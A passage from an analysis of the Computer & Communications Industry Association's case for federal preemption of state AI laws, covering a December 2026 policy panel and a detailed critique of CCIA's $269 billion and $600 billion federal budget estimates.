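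A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. That is easy when two laws differ only in a deadline, but much harder if a state requires faster reports than the federal act while covering fewer kinds of incident. Companies might have to wait for a court to decide which rule applied, so CCIA's worry about uncertainty is well founded on this point.

### The December 2026 panel

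"Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said at a Washington conference on AI and broadband on 1 December 2026. "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Schruers's remark is compatible with CCIA's October 2025 filing, though it sounds softer. In the filing, CCIA called it "critical" that Congress fully preempt the states wherever it preempts them at all. CCIA had objected to a floor because it would leave the patchwork in place, so it already saw preemption as a means to uniformity. Schruers neither accepted a floor nor ruled one out, but he still wanted one standard that companies could follow in all 50 states, which by CCIA's earlier reasoning a floor cannot provide.

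The contrast with May 2025 is sharper. The moratorium that Schruers welcomed then would have blocked state laws without creating a national standard, but by December 2026 he was discussing what a standard might contain. On mandatory audits, he said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure, and he suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. CCIA seems more willing to talk about federal rules than it was in 2025, but there is no good evidence that it has dropped its objection to a federal floor. Schruers also had a tactical reason to sound flexible, because Democrats were about to take over the House and the main bill was moving towards a floor.

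In CCIA's other publication that day, the release on its 2026 report on state AI laws, state policy director Megan Stokes called a consistent national approach "essential". When CCIA (2025) released the previous year's report, Stokes had asked only for state legislation that was "precise, risk-based, and workable in practice". This suggests that CCIA's state team now puts more weight on a national law.

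At the conference, Schruers supported his case with examples of conflicting laws. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do so. States might also define AI products differently. He argued that such differences burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. These are better arguments for full preemption than the number of state laws, because a company cannot satisfy contradictory laws by following the strictest one.

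Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He called them "laboratories of democracy" that could test approaches for Congress to build on. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division is close to the partial preemption CCIA requested in 2025. But Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. The original Section 9(b) would have barred new state rules on both subjects.

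Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, agreed with Schruers that a federal law could bring consistency. He wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that states had enacted. Courts could then resolve any direct conflict through ordinary conflict preemption, the rule that a state law gives way when a company cannot obey both it and the federal law.

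Butler's proposal could produce much of the harmony that Schruers described, since states would have less reason to go beyond a federal law that already matched the strictest state laws. It would also extend nationwide many of the obligations that CCIA has opposed in California, New York and Connecticut.

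## CCIA's estimate that preemption would save $600 billion

CCIA also argued for preemption on budget grounds. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in May 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. In November he raised the estimate to about $600 billion and no longer presented it as a maximum. Most of the larger figure comes from crediting preemption with everything that AI would add to the economy under one forecast.

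Wagener made the first estimate in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), two weeks after CCIA welcomed the House moratorium. The second appeared on 28 November, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the defense bill. Both estimates are the sum of savings on federal contracts and increased tax receipts.

### The arithmetic

The federal government spent about $126 billion on professional services contractors, such as consultants, accountants and lawyers, in the 2024 fiscal year. Wagener projected that this spending would total $1.3 trillion over a decade. To estimate the government's savings, he assumed that preemption would raise these firms' adoption of AI by 20% and multiplied this by the productivity gain from using AI. To estimate the additional tax receipts, he estimated how much output preemption would add over ten years and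 multiplied it by the share of GDP that the government usually collects.

| Step | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Gain after multiplying by 20% more adoption | 5% | 3% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Added output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | about $3.24 trillion |
| Federal receipts as a share of GDP | 17% | 17.3% |
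| Added receipts | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | about $600 billion |

The procurement saving fell only because Wagener replaced the 25% gain with 15%. The 25% figure came from research on tasks that people did with AI's help, which make up only part of a job, while the 15% figure covers a user's whole working week. Wagener (2025), in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, asked workers who used generative AI how many extra hours they would have needed without it. They reported about six on average, or 15% of a 40-hour week. The newer figure is an improvement, though people may misjudge how long their work would otherwise have taken.

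The next step, multiplying 15% by 20% to get a 3% productivity gain, works only if an extra 20 percentage points of the workforce start using AI. In the survey, 38% of workers used it at work in July 2025. A 20% increase on that would be less than 8 points, which would cut the productivity gain to about 1.1% and the saving to about $15 billion. Professional services firms may well have started above 38%, so the saving on this reading could be somewhat larger. Wagener also assumed that competition would make contractors pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

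The receipts rose because Wagener changed how he added up growth. In May he took a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth, worth about $120 billion at 2025 levels of output, and counted the same $120 billion in each of the ten years. But faster growth accumulates, so an economy that grows 0.4 points faster every year is about 0.4% larger after one year than it would otherwise be, and 0.8% larger after two. If he had let the $120 billion build up this way, he would have reached about $6.6 trillion in added output and $1.1 trillion in receipts.

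In November he did let the gains build up, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, but started from a much more cautious forecast. The November method is better in this respect, but neither change to the receipts calculation came from new evidence about state laws.

### Where the $561 billion comes from

The forecast comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimated that AI would make US output 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that firms could profitably hand to AI (just under 10% of GDP) by the savings on that work (about 25% of labor costs) and by the speed of adoption. He expected the share and the savings to grow, and based the speed of adoption on the earlier spread of personal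 computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones.

Arnon's calculation does not account for state AI laws or their preemption. Yet CCIA added his 1.5% to the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) projection of GDP for 2035, labelled the result "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs", and treated the whole difference as the effect of preemption. To isolate that effect, Wagener needed to subtract a forecast of output with AI but without preemption from a forecast with both. He used CBO's projection as the forecast without preemption, in effect assuming that AI would add nothing to output for ten years unless Congress acted.

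Wagener's own article does not support that assumption. He wrote that without preemption AI adoption "would likely slow significantly", pushing "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window, so some of the $561 billion would still arrive within it. His survey is even harder to reconcile with the estimate. It found that the share of workers using generative AI on the job had risen from 31% to 38% in four months of 2025, and he calculated that this use already implied a productivity gain of nearly 6% across the economy. CCIA (2025) announced these results ten days before publishing the $600 billion estimate, and called generative AI the fastest-adopted technology in history. All this happened without preemption, although many of the 2025 state laws had not yet taken effect.

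The receipts shrink in proportion to preemption's share of the gain. They would be about $281 billion if preemption accounted for half of the gain, and about $112 billion if it accounted for a fifth. These shares are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one. A fifth has some connection to CCIA's reasoning, because Wagener assumed 20% more adoption when he estimated the procurement saving. He applied no such limit to the receipts, which make up more than 90% of the total.

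In the same study, Arnon estimated that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, in what he called a "very preliminary analysis". That estimate covers all of AI's effects on the budget and does not depend on a preemption law, yet it is $161 billion less than the receipts CCIA attributed to preemption alone.

Third Way, a center-left think tank, reached a similar result. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, Gaudette and Moller (2026) applied CBO's rules of thumb for how economic changes affect the budget to Arnon's growth figures, and found that AI could reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035. CCIA's calculation doesn't account for two effects that Gaudette and Moller pointed out: faster growth tends to raise interest rates, and companies can deduct AI investments from their taxable income in the short term.

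The timing of the gains makes a smaller difference. Wagener spread the 1.5% evenly, at about 0.15 percentage points a year, whereas Arnon expected AI to add only 0.09 points in 2027 and about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s. Using Arnon's timing would lower the ten-year receipts by roughly a tenth.

The estimate is also partly out of date. According to Gaudette and Moller, CBO raised its projection of annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points in its February 2026 outlook because of AI. No preemption law was in force at the time. Adding Arnon's full 1.5% to CBO's newer projection would count some of the same growth twice.

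### CCIA's defense

CCIA gave three reasons why state laws would slow adoption. Developers would spend time on state-specific features and contracts instead of improving their products. Fifty sets of rules would split the country into smaller markets, giving companies less reason to invest in any of them. The risk of lawsuits in one state could keep a category of tools out of that state, or out of the entire country if insurers refused to cover them.

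These are plausible mechanisms. CCIA could even use Arnon's adoption curve to argue that AI might spread more slowly than he projected if states regulate it more heavily than they regulated personal computers or smartphones. Preemption would then protect part of the 1.5%. But CCIA would still need to estimate the size of that part and subtract the burden of any national AI law that replaced the state laws.

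Wagener also called his estimate conservative because he had used the lowest of four forecasts. He calculated that Vanguard's forecast implied $5.3 trillion a year in extra US output by 2035, Goldman Sachs's $4.5 trillion, McKinsey's $2.9 trillion, and Penn Wharton's, which he used, $660 billion. This argument is the better part of the defense. If McKinsey were right, preemption would need to provide less than a quarter of AI's gain to add $660 billion a year. AI's total gain could well be that large. Gaudette and Moller cite work by the Budget Lab at Yale, based on a survey of experts, in which AI cuts the annual deficit by 1.6% of GDP by 2035, or by 0.8% after allowing for harm to the labor market.

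However, Penn Wharton's forecast was not the lowest available, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) describes it as a middle-ground estimate. Daron Acemoglu, the economist whose method Arnon adapted, expected AI to raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, partly because he counted fewer tasks as open to automation. Under Wagener's method, that would produce receipts of less than $250 billion. Even with a low forecast of AI's total effect, crediting all of that effect to preemption would not be cautious.

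### How to measure the effect of state laws

The missing number is how much state laws change AI adoption. Researchers could estimate it by measuring adoption among a state's businesses before and after its law took effect, then comparing the change with that in states without such a law over the same period. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses this approach to study how state rules affect candidates' use of AI-generated content. It counts a candidate as regulated only if the election fell after the law took effect, and accounts for candidates in the same state not being independent cases.

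For businesses, some of the data already exist. The Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and the results are available by state. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that the differences between states and regions were still small and not meaningful. Most of the AI laws were very new at the time, so this is only weak evidence against CCIA.

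Simple comparisons between states do not support CCIA's position either. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) lists Utah, California, New York, Virginia and the District of Columbia as the places with the highest use of Anthropic's Claude relative to their working-age population. According to CCIA's table, the four states each enacted between three and ten AI laws in 2025, above the national average of 2.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025) compared the number of AI laws in each state with search interest in ChatGPT, and concluded that the laws did not reduce interest and might encourage it.

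But the group campaigns against preemption, and searching for a chatbot is very different from installing AI in a company. States with large technology industries may also use more AI and pass more laws about it, without either causing the other.

Even a careful comparison of states could miss part of the effect. If a developer delays a product everywhere because of a law in California, adoption falls in Texas too, and the two states may look the same. Researchers would also need evidence from developers, such as records of delayed releases, compliance spending and products withheld from particular states. Schruers's warning about services leaving some states, which Keith reported, would be stronger if CCIA listed the services that have left.

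Researchers would also have to separate the effect of state laws from the effects of everything else that slows a new technology. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who had supported the moratorium, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the same "frictions, transition costs, and organizational barriers" that slowed the spread of electricity and tractors would slow the spread of AI. Preemption would remove few of these obstacles.

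### Use by the press and Congress

No independent economist or government office appears to have published a review of either CCIA estimate. Reporters mostly repeated the November figure as CCIA presented it. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, attributed it to CCIA, gave its two parts and noted which companies CCIA lobbies for, but did not examine the method. S&P Global (2025) described it as the saving from a "10-year pause" on state AI rules, but Wagener had estimated the effect of preemption over a ten-year budget period and did not specify a ten-year pause. A year later, Broadband Breakfast said the figure rested on CCIA's own assumptions and asked whether it could persuade a Democratic House.

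CCIA had wanted Congress to count the gains in "fiscal impact scores", the official estimates of a bill's effect on the budget. A large saving would have been useful in mid-2025, when the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd Rule. But CBO's main estimate for the budget bill was a conventional one. American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* explains that conventional estimates leave out effects on the wider economy. Such an estimate would exclude the tax receipts CCIA projected, because they depend entirely on faster economic growth.

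There is no sign that members of Congress relied on either figure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected statements in favor of the moratorium from about a dozen organizations, including business groups and Americans for Tax Reform. The organizations wrote about start-ups, competition with China and the patchwork of state laws, and none cited CCIA's $269 billion figure.

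In November, Wagener suggested ways for Congress to use the $600 billion, such as a $2,500 "AI dividend check" for every adult citizen. By his figures, the checks would cost about $597 billion. If preemption accounted for only a fifth of AI's growth, the government would gain about $151 billion, including the full procurement saving, and the checks would add nearly $450 billion to deficits.
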